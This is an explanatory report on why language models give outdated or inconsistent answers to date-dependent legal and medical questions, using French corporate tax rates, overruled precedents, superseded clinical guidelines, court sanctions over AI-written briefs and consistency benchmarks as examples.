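# Reliability of time-sensitive answers from language models in legal and clinical decision support

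## When does the right answer depend on the date?

The right answer to many legal and medical questions changes over time. Legislatures amend statutes, courts overrule earlier decisions, medical societies revise their guidelines, and new treatments lengthen survival. Lawyers and doctors now put such questions to language models. A model may state a rule accurately and still mislead them because the rule applies to a different year.

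The reference date is the date that determines which answer is right, such as the day of the events in a legal case or the day of treatment. The day asked is the day someone asks the model the question. These dates are the same when a doctor asks how to treat the patient in the room, but they are years apart when a lawyer asks about a contract signed in 2016. A change point, which is a date on which the right answer changes, may fall between them.

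### A tax rate that changed every year

Article 219 of the French general tax code sets the standard rate of tax on company profits. According to IPP's *Taux normal*, a table of past rates from a French policy research institute, the rate had been 33.33% since 1993. The finance law for 2018 lowered it in steps. DGFiP's *IS* (2018), a notice from the French tax authority, shows that each step applied according to the date a company's financial year began, and that the first €500,000 of profit was taxed at only 28% in 2018 and 2019. Parliament later slowed the cuts for large companies, according to the authority's revised page, DGFiP's *IS* (2020).

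| Financial year opened in | Standard rate | Rate at turnover of €250 million or more | Tax on €2 million of profit at the standard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | €640,000 |
| 2019 | 31% | 33⅓% | €605,000 |
| 2020 | 28% | 31% | €560,000 |
| 2021 | 26.5% | 27.5% | €530,000 |
| 2022 and after | 25% | 25% | €500,000 |

The last column accounts for the 28% band, which lasted through 2020 for large companies, but leaves out surcharges and the reduced rate for small businesses. An adviser who applied today's 25% rate to the 2018 profit would understate the tax by €140,000.

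All of these rates come from the same article. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026), a study of how models handle French tax law, points out that an article keeps its number when its content changes, so a citation to "article 219" needs a date to identify a rule. Each version has start and end dates and has legal effect only between them. Successive versions often differ by a single figure, which makes them hard to tell apart for software that searches by similarity of wording, and almost as hard for a hurried reader.

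### Why courts apply old law

Parliament adopts a statute and the state promulgates it, but it sometimes enters into force only years later. Cymbler and colleagues found versions of French tax articles that will not take effect until 2031. An amendment replaces part of the text from a certain day, and a repeal ends the statute's effect. Many texts that read like law never take effect. In September 2022, three members of the National Assembly proposed replacing "25%" in article 219 with "33.3%" (Tellier, Lebon and Sansu, 2022, *Amendement n° I-CF492*). The amendment failed, but the document is still public, and it names the right article and gives a precise rate.

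When the law changes between an event and the trial, the court generally applies the law in force at the time of the event, a principle called non-retroactivity. The usual justification is that people can only follow rules that exist when they act, and that later rules should not change the consequences of a contract or investment already made. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese court deciding a dispute in 2023 over a guarantee from 2016. China's Civil Code replaced the earlier statutes on guarantees in 2021, but the court still has to start from the law of 2016. Courts therefore continue to use repealed law for as long as disputes about old events continue to arise.

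The difficulty is deciding which event determines the applicable law. A guarantee is signed on one day, the debtor defaults on another and the creditor sues on a third, and the law may change between them. Legislatures deal with this through transitional provisions, which assign some situations to the old law and others to the new. In China, the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation in 2020 on how the Civil Code applies over time. Huang and colleagues note exceptions that let a newer provision govern an older event, for instance to fill a gap in the earlier law or to better protect the parties' rights. Rules of court procedure, by contrast, commonly apply to pending cases from the day they take effect.

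Tax laws can apply retroactively more freely than laws in most other fields. de Courson (2021) explains in *loi organique limitant le recours aux dispositions fiscales de portée rétroactive*, a report to the French National Assembly, that the Civil Code limits laws to the future but is itself an ordinary statute, so a later tax statute can set it aside. Only the ban on harsher criminal penalties for past acts has constitutional rank. Under what French lawyers call "small retroactivity", a finance law promulgated at the end of December governs the profits of the year then ending. This is not formally retroactive, because the event that triggers corporate tax is the close of the financial year, a few days later. "Great retroactivity" applies a law to triggering events that are already over, and the Constitutional Council requires a sufficient reason of general interest for it, beyond the wish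 to raise revenue.

Article 219 is a case of the second kind. On 11 July 2019 the French Sénat, the upper house of parliament, adopted a text that restored the 33⅓% rate for large companies for financial years opened in 2019 and closed on or after 6 March. Suppose a large company had a short financial year that ran from 1 January to 31 March 2019. If asked for that year's rate, its accountant would have been right to answer 31% in May and 33⅓% in August. The answer depended on the date of the question because the law had changed retroactively, whereas a question about the past usually has the same answer whenever it is asked.

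### Precedents reach back

Courts change the law as well, above all in common-law countries such as England and the United States, where the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. A precedent is good law on a given point if no court has overruled or reversed it, and no statute has replaced it, on that point. A case can therefore remain good law on only some of the points it decided. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, overruled the doctrine of its 1984 decision in *Chevron*, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A brief filed since then that relies on *Chevron* for that doctrine is wrong. But the Court left the specific holdings of earlier cases in place, including *Chevron*'s own holding about the Clean Air Act, so a lawyer may still cite the case for that.

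Overruling also differs from amendment in which events it affects. A court normally applies its new reading of the law to the past events of the case before it and to other cases that are still open. A lawyer arguing today about events in 2020 will therefore usually need the statute as it stood in 2020 and the case law as it stands today. A tool that applies a single date filter to both will get one of them wrong.

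### Medicine looks forward and back

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a professional society or public body issues for the care of a condition. The issuer periodically reviews new trials and newly approved drugs and publishes a new edition. Advice that the new edition drops becomes a superseded recommendation. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, treat each edition as a snapshot of medical knowledge at its date. Their example is the obesity guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, which changed as new weight-loss drugs became available. A treatment that was appropriate under the 2018 edition may no longer be recommended in the 2024 edition.

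For present care, the reference date is the day of treatment, regardless of when the illness began, so non-retroactivity has no counterpart. Someone who developed obesity in 2018 and sees a doctor today should get the treatment that the newest guideline supports.

By contrast, an auditor who reads a chart from 2019 to see whether the doctor followed accepted practice needs the 2018 edition, as does a researcher who wants to know why so many patients that year received a particular drug. Negligence claims work in much the same way, because the court asks what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the knowledge of the time. In the classic English case, *Roe v Minister of Health*, two patients were left paralysed in 1947 after spinal injections of an anaesthetic, into which disinfectant had seeped through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. The Court of Appeal found no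 negligence in 1954 because the profession had not known of that danger at the time of the operations. Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident of 1947 "with 1954 spectacles". A guideline is only part of the evidence in such a claim, because good doctors sometimes have reasons to depart from one and ordinary practice may be ahead of or behind the published text.

A prognosis also depends on the date, though less visibly. Researchers have to follow patients for five years to calculate five-year survival directly, so a figure published in 2026 covers only patients diagnosed in 2021 or earlier. If a much better drug arrived in 2023, the figure describes survival before that drug. A doctor counseling a newly diagnosed patient has to allow for this, often with only early trial results to go on. An expert witness assessing how a missed diagnosis in 2015 harmed a patient starts instead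 from the odds under the treatments that existed then.

### Where a model's answer comes from

A model that answers closed book, without search or supplied documents, relies on what it learned in training. Its training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on current guidelines fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training text, while older ones have had years to accumulate citations. If that is right, a rule can be issued well before the cutoff and still appear only rarely in the training text. The French rate of 26.5%, which applied for a single year, presumably appears less often than the 33⅓% rate, which applied for a quarter of a century. Even so, article 219 is probably an easy case. Cymbler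 and colleagues use it as an illustration but build their scored questions on obscure thresholds and allowances, because leading models reliably memorise the well-known rates.

Developers can reduce the dependence on memory through retrieval: software fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. What the model can then get right depends on the collection. Cymbler and colleagues compared three arrangements, which article 219 shows clearly:

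- Closed book, the model has to recall that the rate for 2018 was 33⅓%.
- With retrieval from the current code, it receives the text of article 219 in force today, which gives 25%. The article is the right one, but the answer for 2018 is not in it.
- With date-conditioned retrieval, the software keeps every version of the article and supplies the one whose period of validity contains the reference date.

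The archives needed for the third arrangement exist, at least in France. Légifrance's *Code général des impôts* (2024), a copy of the tax code from the state's legal website, shows on its first page the date for which the text is valid, 18 September 2024, and the date of the last data update, 1 September.

A date filter still needs the correct date, and the case of large companies in 2019 shows how easily it can fail. A filter set to 1 January 2019, when the financial year opened, retrieves a text that lacks the return to 33⅓%, which parliament added in July. A filter set to 31 December, when an ordinary financial year closed, retrieves the right text. For the short year that ended in March, neither the opening nor the closing date works, and the system also needs the transitional clause.

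Web search draws on a much larger and less orderly collection. A search for the French corporate tax rate can return the tax authority's March 2017 page, DGFiP's *IS* (2017), which the authority marks as having ended on 1 August 2018. It can also return the 2018 notice, which gave a 2019 rate of 31% that turned out to be wrong for large companies, or the failed 2022 amendment. All three are genuine official documents, so checking that a source is authentic does not show whether it applies.

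A model has no internal clock, so it has access to the current date only if its input includes it. Consumer chat services commonly insert the date into the system prompt, the instructions the operator places ahead of the user's message. A firm that builds its own legal or clinical tool on a model has to do the same or let the model look up the date. Otherwise the model has to estimate the date, and its training data biases that estimate towards a time near the training cutoff.

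### What a correct answer looks like

The standard French corporate tax rate for a financial year opened on 1 January 2018 is 33⅓%, with 28% on the first €500,000. Because the question states its date, the answer is the same whether it is asked in 2018 or 2026. Such questions still need careful wording. A sample question from Cymbler and colleagues asks about years opening "on or after 1 January 2018" and expects 33⅓%. Read literally, the phrase also includes 2019 and every later year. The expected answer makes sense only to readers who know that French tax texts use such phrases to mark the beginning of one step in a schedule.

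Other questions imply the date. A finance director may write that the tax office is auditing the accounts closed on 31 December 2020. If the financial year ran for twelve months, it began on 1 January 2020, and the rate was 28%, or 31% on profit above €500,000 if turnover reached €250 million. A good answer states this inference so that the director can correct it if the year was shorter. The meaning of a relative expression depends on when the question is asked. In December 2026, "five years ago" means 2021, when the rate was 26.5%, but a year earlier it meant 2020, when the rate was 28%. A model cannot work this out without the date of the question, even if it has complete information about the law.

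Many questions give no date. "What is the corporate tax rate in France?" is in the present tense, so it is sensible to read it as asking for the rate on the day of the question. That rate is 25% for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2022, according to *La fiscalité des entreprises en France* (2025), a guide from Business France, the national investment agency. The answer should include the starting date so that a reader with an earlier year in mind can notice the mismatch. "What rate applies to my client's profit of €2 million?" is harder, since the client may be disputing an old assessment. The system should ask which financial year is at issue, or give the current rate and say that earlier years differ.

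For the largest companies, even an answer about current tax must include more than the standard rate. Business France lists a surcharge for 2025 on companies with turnover of €1 billion or more, and a Sénat report records it for 2026 as well. The 2027 budget bill, presented on 1 October 2026, would keep the surcharge but cut its yield from €7.3 billion to €5 billion, according to MoneyVox's *Budget 2027* (2026). While the bill is pending, a system answering such a company should give the law in force and mention the bill as a proposal. It should also warn that, under small retroactivity, a finance law promulgated in the last days of December can still change the tax on the year about to close.

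## How often do law and medical guidance change, and what harm follows?

Few provisions change as often as the French corporate tax rate did between 2018 and 2022. Thai court decisions are a better guide to ordinary law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts and found that 79,394 of them (50.7%) relied on at least one statutory provision that has since changed.

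### Half of Thai decisions cite law that has changed

For each decision, the researchers took the wording of the cited statutes on the day of the ruling and checked whether it still matched the law as of 1 September 2026. They counted a decision if at least one section it cited had changed, and put decisions that cited both amended and repealed sections in the repealed column.

| Court | Decisions | Cites amended law | Cites repealed law | Total changed |
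|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court (since 1935) | 51,566 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court (since 1998) | 2,025 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts (since 2001) | 101,315 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases (since 2016) | 1,744 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

The Supreme Court works mostly with legal codes that parliament has amended piece by piece over decades. The Constitutional Court's share is high because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and again in 2017. The specialised appeal court has the lowest share, but its oldest decisions are only ten years old.

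In 2014, the Supreme Court rejected a woman's claim to a lump sum from the Social Security Fund after her insured sister died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. The law did not then list siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A reader who compares the ruling with the current law could wrongly conclude that the court made a mistake.

The share of decisions that cite changed law rises with age because a decision usually cites several sections, and each may be amended in any year. As a rough guide to the pace, 2.3% of the citations to the Thai Civil and Commercial Code in an earlier benchmark by the same group were out of date after two years. If a decision cites five sections, and each independently has a 2.3% chance of changing every two years, the probability that none changes in ten years is 0.977 to the power of 25, or about 56%. So 44% of such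 decisions would cite changed law after one decade, and 69% after two. The actual pace has been faster, presumably because tax, criminal and administrative law change more quickly than a civil code. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that in half of the cases from the 2010s, a cited section changed within five years.

Some amendments change only a law's wording, as in 331 of the 759 benchmark cases with amended sections that the researchers examined closely. For example, the section on dividing property after divorce now refers to "each spouse" instead of the man and the woman, but the equal split remains. If the same proportion held across the audit, the share of decisions affected by an amended rule or a repeal would fall from 51% to about 35%. This correction is rough because the benchmark favours difficult cases and a new act may keep the substance of the one it repeals.

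Starting the audit from the day of the decision introduces an error in the other direction, because the audit misses any change in the law between the events of a case and the ruling.

The audit shows that a tool built on an archive of judgments will constantly encounter statements of law that were correct when written but are now outdated. It does not measure how likely a lawyer's next question is to involve changed law. Many questions concern present law, and lawyers cite recent decisions more than old ones. The pace of legal change is not slowing. Of the 1,031 acts that the Thai parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amended or repealed existing statutes, and the proportion rose from 53% in the 2000s to 65% in the 2020s.

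*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that higher courts in the United States later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions on appeal. The estimate leaves out decisions overruled by later cases and changes in the statutes that decisions cite. The researchers were building a search tool with New Jersey's public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. They considered searching all state and federal case law but judged it too unreliable without information on whether each case was still good law.

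### How long medical advice lasts

Medicine has no official text with a start and end date for every sentence, so researchers have had to judge whether guidance is still valid by reviewing new evidence or comparing editions. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) reviewed 17 American guidelines with the help of experts. Seven needed a major update and six a minor one. The researchers estimated that one in ten guidelines was out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years.

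A guideline can need an update while most of its advice still holds. In *The Validity of Recommendations from Clinical Guidelines* (2014), Martínez García and colleagues therefore followed 113 individual recommendations from four Spanish guidelines. About 92% were still valid after one year and 78% after four.

Strong recommendations change too. In *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations* (2014), Neuman and colleagues checked whether 619 recommendations of the highest class, which are for treatments or tests that doctors should use, appeared in the next edition. The societies had kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9% and dropped the other 11%. A committee may drop advice because it has become obvious, so omission does not always mean rejection. The societies kept about 90% of recommendations based on several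 randomised trials, compared with 74% of those based on expert opinion.

The most quoted figure on reversals comes from *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013), which reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or worse, while 138 confirmed it. The 40% figure does not apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts and a leading journal has reason to prefer surprising results.

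Professional societies endorsed tight control of blood sugar in intensive care after a promising trial in 2001. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR, 2009) reported a much larger trial, with about 6,100 patients. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of those with a looser target. A hospital that kept to the old advice could therefore expect about 26 more deaths per 1,000 such patients. Outdated advice is rarely this dangerous. More often the patient misses a somewhat better drug or has an unnecessary test.

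### Who consults the models

Estimates of how many lawyers use language models vary, largely because the surveys differ in their respondents and questions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters survey of 1,702 respondents in which use of such tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports another 2025 survey, in which 54% of lawyers in American private firms used generative AI at work for at least one purpose. Both figures are more than a year old and are probably too low now.

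For date-sensitive questions, what people use AI for matters more than how many use it. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 73% of users named legal research, where an outdated rule does the most damage. In a 2024 survey of 558 Bavarian attorneys, Prior and colleagues found almost the same share among those who were using AI tools or planning to.

Doctors use AI largely for paperwork. The American Medical Association's surveys found that the share of US physicians using some form of health AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, but that figure includes drafting notes and translating. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, Blease and colleagues (2024) asked 1,006 British general practitioners specifically about generative tools. One in five had used them in clinical practice, and 28% of the users who gave details had asked for possible diagnoses. These surveys predate the current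 models.

None of these surveys measured how many questions depended on a date or whether users checked the answers, so multiplying the rate of change by the rate of use would not give the number of wrong answers, let alone the number of people harmed.

### Overruled cases in court filings

Court rulings provide the best record of actual harm, because judges read the citations and write down what is wrong with them. A clear example is the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* (2025). A lawyer admitted that he had used ChatGPT to write two motions and had not read the cases in them. Two of the cases did not exist, and a third was real but irrelevant. The remaining two were real and no longer good law:

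- *Dow Chemical*, a 2009 decision, which the same court had reversed and vacated in 2012.
- *Eavenson*, a 1985 appeal decision, which the lawyer cited to show that he could appeal at once against an order to pay fees. The US Supreme Court had rejected that position in 1999, and the appeal court acknowledged in 2001 that *Eavenson* was no longer good law on the point.

The lawyer defended only *Eavenson*, calling it a proper citation that had been "overturned partially". The judge replied that a quick look in a legal database would have shown the problem, fined him $2,500 and ordered him to take a one-hour course on AI and legal ethics.

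The harm to a client is clearer in a Georgia appeal, although the role of AI there is uncertain. Terrell Tolbert had waited about 13 years for a court to review his conviction for aggravated assault. His lawyer's brief relied on a 1987 case about jury instructions whose rule the state's Supreme Court had overruled in 2001. The brief also contained invented quotations and cited many cases that did not support the argument. In *Tolbert v. The State*, Judge Hodges (2026) wrote that the court treated every argument as abandoned, though some of the issues might have had merit. The court upheld the conviction and referred the lawyer to the state bar, but made no finding on how the errors arose. The overruled case was only one of many defects, so Tolbert might have lost the appeal without it. A footnote mentions another case in the brief that the Supreme Court declared superseded only after the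 lawyer had filed, so a check on the day of filing could not have found that ruling.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of rulings on AI-generated errors in court documents. Its "Outdated Advice" category has labels for overturned cases and repealed law. Charlotin lists *Tolbert* there and marks the use of AI as "implied". The category includes two of 50 rulings from 13 to 26 January 2026 and none of the 50 from 19 to 29 May. Of these 100 rulings, 89 involve fabricated material, usually an invented case. Two short periods cannot give a reliable rate for the whole database, which is growing fast. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October, 1,264 of them from 2026.

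Other entries in Charlotin's database also combine outdated law with invented cases. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado case from November 2025, Charlotin records one use of repealed law, four invented cases, and a fine and costs of $28,000. In *Berg v. Wondra*, from Oregon a month later, a man without a lawyer received a warning after citing two overturned cases and one invented one, according to Charlotin. People without lawyers account for about 60% of the American cases in the database, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and they are less likely to have access to the commercial services that flag overruled cases.

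In all of these cases, the outdated authority was found alongside an invented case or a false quotation. The errors may occur together, or courts may notice outdated authority only when it appears with more conspicuous errors. The database includes a ruling only if the court discusses the use of AI, and a single overruled case in an otherwise sound brief gives a judge no reason to suspect that AI was used. Lawyers cited overruled cases long before language models existed, and without a count from those years, nobody can say whether the models have made this more common. Rodriguez describes citations to overruled cases as one sign by which federal judges recognise AI-written filings, but the only ruling he cites for this is *Bunce*.

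### Why outdated advice is harder to notice

Looking up a citation exposes an invented case but not an overruled one. An overruled case has the right name and number, the quotation is accurate, and the court did decide what the brief says. Only the case's later history shows the problem. Automated checks have the same limit. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) counts a citation as hallucinated if no such case exists or if the name does not match the reference, and notes that this criterion misses a real case cited for something it does not support. The criterion would also miss an overruled case.

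Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries and wrong interpretations harder to detect than citation errors. According to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that AI errors now often take the form of false statements about real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. If models invent fewer cases as they improve, outdated cases will make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and readers will see fewer obvious mistakes that might prompt them to check.

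There is much less clinical evidence, with few published case reports of harm from a chatbot's advice, and the best-known report concerns a mistake other than outdated information. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting salt from his diet and then replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning and psychosis. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT.

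A superseded medical recommendation would be much harder to trace than an error in a legal brief. An opposing lawyer looks for faults in a brief and a judge must rule on it, but a treatment decision usually gets no such scrutiny. The outdated advice also matches what many doctors learned in training and guidelines that are still online. If the patient does badly, the illness alone could explain it, since some patients do badly even on the best current treatment. Unless the doctor records that a model suggested the treatment, nobody who reviews the chart later can link the treatment to the model.

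## In what ways can a model's answers diverge across dates?

Outdated advice is hard to detect once someone has acted on it, so researchers try to find it beforehand. They ask a model the same question repeatedly, changing one thing each time, and compare the answers.

| What the tester changes | What stays fixed | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
| The reference date | Wording and day asked | Changes its answer at the change point and nowhere else |
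| The day asked | Wording and reference date | Keeps its answer, unless the law for that date has changed retroactively or someone has corrected an error |
| The wording | Both dates | Keeps its answer |

The day a question is asked should affect an answer about a past date only when there has been a retroactive change or an error correction. Retroactive changes include the 2019 rise in the French tax on large companies and court decisions that overrule a precedent. As for errors, an official publisher can fix a misprint, or a developer can release a new model that no longer gets a rate wrong. Later medical discoveries should not change the answer, because they do not alter what doctors could have known at the time.

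To test how the day a question is asked affects the answer, separately from the date the question is about, the question has to state the latter date in full. With "What is the rate now?", both dates change together.

### Why a constant answer can be consistent and wrong

Suppose a tester asks whether a French company with turnover below €250 million faced a standard corporate tax rate above 30% in a financial year starting on 1 January of a given year. The rate fell from 31% to 28% in 2020, so the answer should change from yes to no that year.

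| Pattern | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Right | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Constant | No | No | No | No | No | No | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| Erratic | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 4 of 6 | 5 |
| One year late | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 of 6 | 1 |

A model that applies today's rate regardless of the year asked about produces the constant pattern. It may answer "no" for every wording and every day of the year, and so pass two of the three comparisons, while being wrong about every year before 2020. This error is newer-law bias, whereas a constant "yes" would be staleness. A test limited to 2020 and later would give full marks to a model that always answers "no", so the test must include years before and after the change.

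The erratic model gets more years right than the constant one, but a lawyer could not tell which of its answers to trust. Counting how often the answer changes is not enough either, because the model in the last row changes its answer once, as it should, but in the wrong year.

Real models have produced the constant pattern. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly named Nawaz Sharif but gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. The researchers suggest that the model may default to the most popular name.

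A model's verdict can switch back and forth as a date moves, even when the correct answer changes only once. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) reports a test based on British employment tribunals. An employee who claims unfair dismissal generally has three months, less one day, to present the claim, and time spent in compulsory conciliation can extend the period. The test moved the dismissal date in seven cases one day at a time over a range of 61 days, so that each claim went from late to timely at a known point. A correct system would change its verdict once per case, or seven times in all. Small, locally run versions of Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 changed theirs 68 and 117 times, respectively. Their verdicts were right in 65% and 60% of the 427 variants, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 51%.

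How such a test is prepared can affect the scores. Zhyrko and colleagues at first changed only the dismissal date, which made the judgments inconsistent because the text still mentioned a dismissal letter or notice from the original week. When they then moved all the earlier events together, both models' scores rose.

They also built a system in which the model only extracts the dates and ordinary code computes the deadline. With Gemma, the system was right in 90% of the variants it answered, compared with 61% for Gemma alone on the same variants. But it declined to answer a third of all variants, usually because it could not identify which event started the period. With those counted as errors, it did slightly worse than Gemma alone.

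### What consistency scores measure

*Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) defines three scores that distinguish accuracy from consistency. Its test, TeCFaP, has models complete sentences about sequences of events, such as which album a band released immediately after another. Each question has eight wordings for the next event and eight for the previous one.

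- **Temporal factuality** is accuracy with partial credit: the share of the expected answer's words that the model reproduces in unbroken sequence.
- **Temporal consistency** compares the answers to two wordings of the same question. A pair scores one if the answers are identical and zero if they differ, whether or not they are right. Eight wordings make 28 pairs.
- **Temporally consistent factuality** gives credit for a right answer only if all the wordings in that direction produce identical answers.

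Suppose a model answers seven of the eight wordings correctly. Its factuality is 87.5%, and its consistency is 75% because 21 of the 28 pairs agree. Its combined score is zero because it got one wording wrong. The combined score also becomes stricter as the tester adds wordings. A model that gets each wording right 95% of the time, independently, would get all eight right only 66% of the time.

Despite its name, temporal consistency compares answers across different wordings of a question, not across dates. The constant model in the tax example would score 100% on it. Its factuality and combined scores would both be 50%, so a reader could not tell, even from the strict combined score, that every error lies before the change point. Checking that answers change only at the change point requires a separate test across years.

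A high consistency score does not show that a model's answers are right. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, scored 64.9% on consistency but only 3.6% on factuality, and its combined score was 1.5%. It mostly repeated the same wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA scored 13.3% on consistency and had a combined score of zero. Both models are early ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

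### How much the wording matters

Some American judges have asked chatbots what an ordinary reader would understand a word in a contract or statute to mean. To test this use, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes, wording the question nine ways. One wording offered "yes or no", another "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same judgment in all nine wordings. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, accounted for five of those combinations, and in another 63 disputes it gave a different judgment under only one wording.

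Some of these wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered. Without the four most troublesome wordings, the judgments were unanimous in 33% of the combinations. Most of the models were small, and many had no training beyond predicting text or following instructions, so current products are probably more consistent. Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked in the plainest wording, which again shows that a model can be consistent without understanding the question.

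The legal study *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), however, reports that answers converged across model families, settings and variations of the prompt, and that people disagreed with each other much more than the models did. It also points out that estimates of how often an answer flips depend heavily on the measure used. In one scenario from earlier work by Choi, one measure of confidence implied that the answer flipped at least 28% of the time, and another implied at most 3.5%.

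The wording of a date has a large effect on answers to time-sensitive questions. Wallat and colleagues took 3,000 questions based on old news articles and replaced years such as "2019" with phrases such as "5 years ago". The number of correct answers fell by 30% for GPT-4 and by half for a small Llama 3.1, although the models could do the subtraction when asked to do only that. Moving the year from the end of the question to the beginning improved the results by up to 5%. These were 2024 models without search, but it is still easy for a lawyer or doctor to include the year, and preferably the full date, in a question.

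When the same researchers removed the year altogether, the models still gave between 51% and 61% of their previously correct answers. A model that ignores dates can therefore still get credit on a benchmark made up entirely of dated questions, unless the benchmark also includes questions about years in which the answer was different.

### Questions that must agree with each other

All these scores except consistency require an answer key, which is expensive in law because an expert has to establish the right answer for each date. Zhyrko and colleagues devised a test that doesn't need an answer key. They ask a model six questions about the same deadline and check whether the answers agree arithmetically.

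Suppose an employer dismissed someone on 10 January, there was no conciliation, and the employee presented a claim on 14 April. The deadline was 9 April. The model has to give the date of the claim, the deadline, the last day on which the claim would have been in time, the verdict, the number of days late, and whether the claimant complied with the time limit. Four rules connect the answers:

- The last day in time equals the deadline.
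- The number of days late equals the claim date minus the deadline, here five.
- The verdict is "in time" only if the number of days late is zero or less.
- The claimant complied only if the verdict is "in time".

If the model gives 9 April as the deadline and 10 April as the last day that counts as on time, it has contradicted itself. The tester can see this without knowing which date is right.

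The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest model in their study, six questions about each of seven tribunal cases. When they asked each question separately, the model's answers contradicted each other in four cases. When they asked all six in one request, there were no contradictions, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four. The smaller Gemma 4's answers also stopped contradicting each other, and its correct verdicts fell from four of six to two of seven. Within a single request, a model can fit its later answers to its earlier ones, which makes the answers consistent even if the first date is wrong.

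Seven cases are far too few to estimate an error rate. They come from only six judgments, because the researchers evaluated one judgment under two statutes, and published disputes about time limits are not a random sample of such disputes. The decline in GPT-5.4's verdicts is a single case. Even the drop from four contradictions to none is weak evidence, because if the way of asking made no difference, four changed cases would all change in the same direction one time in eight. The researchers treat the cases as a catalogue of possible failures.

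In a separate test, GPT-5.4 had to give a verdict together with its calculation, and in two of seven responses the verdict contradicted the calculation. Across three GPT models, this happened in six of 21 responses. Each time, the calculation showed that the claim was late, but the verdict was that it was timely. A lawyer who read only the verdict would not notice the error and could miss a deadline.

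It remains unclear whether agreement between a model's answers is a useful sign of accuracy. Wallat and colleagues asked models a question and four altered versions of it separately, so the model could not adjust one answer to another. They then used the original answer's agreement with the other four to predict whether it was right. With Llama 3.1, this beat guessing by 14.9%. Still, agreement is much weaker evidence that answers are right than a contradiction is that at least one is wrong.

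### The same question, asked again

A model can also change its answer when nothing about the question has changed. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random according to computed probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely one, but small differences in the calculation remain. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that servers process many users' requests together, and that the other requests in the batch can cause these differences, as can different hardware. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the answer.

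The best evidence in law comes from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They took 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split, summarised them and changed the names. They then asked each model 20 times, at temperature zero, which party should win each case. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

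| Model | Questions with unstable answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |

OpenAI's o1, which could only be run at a temperature of one, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments.

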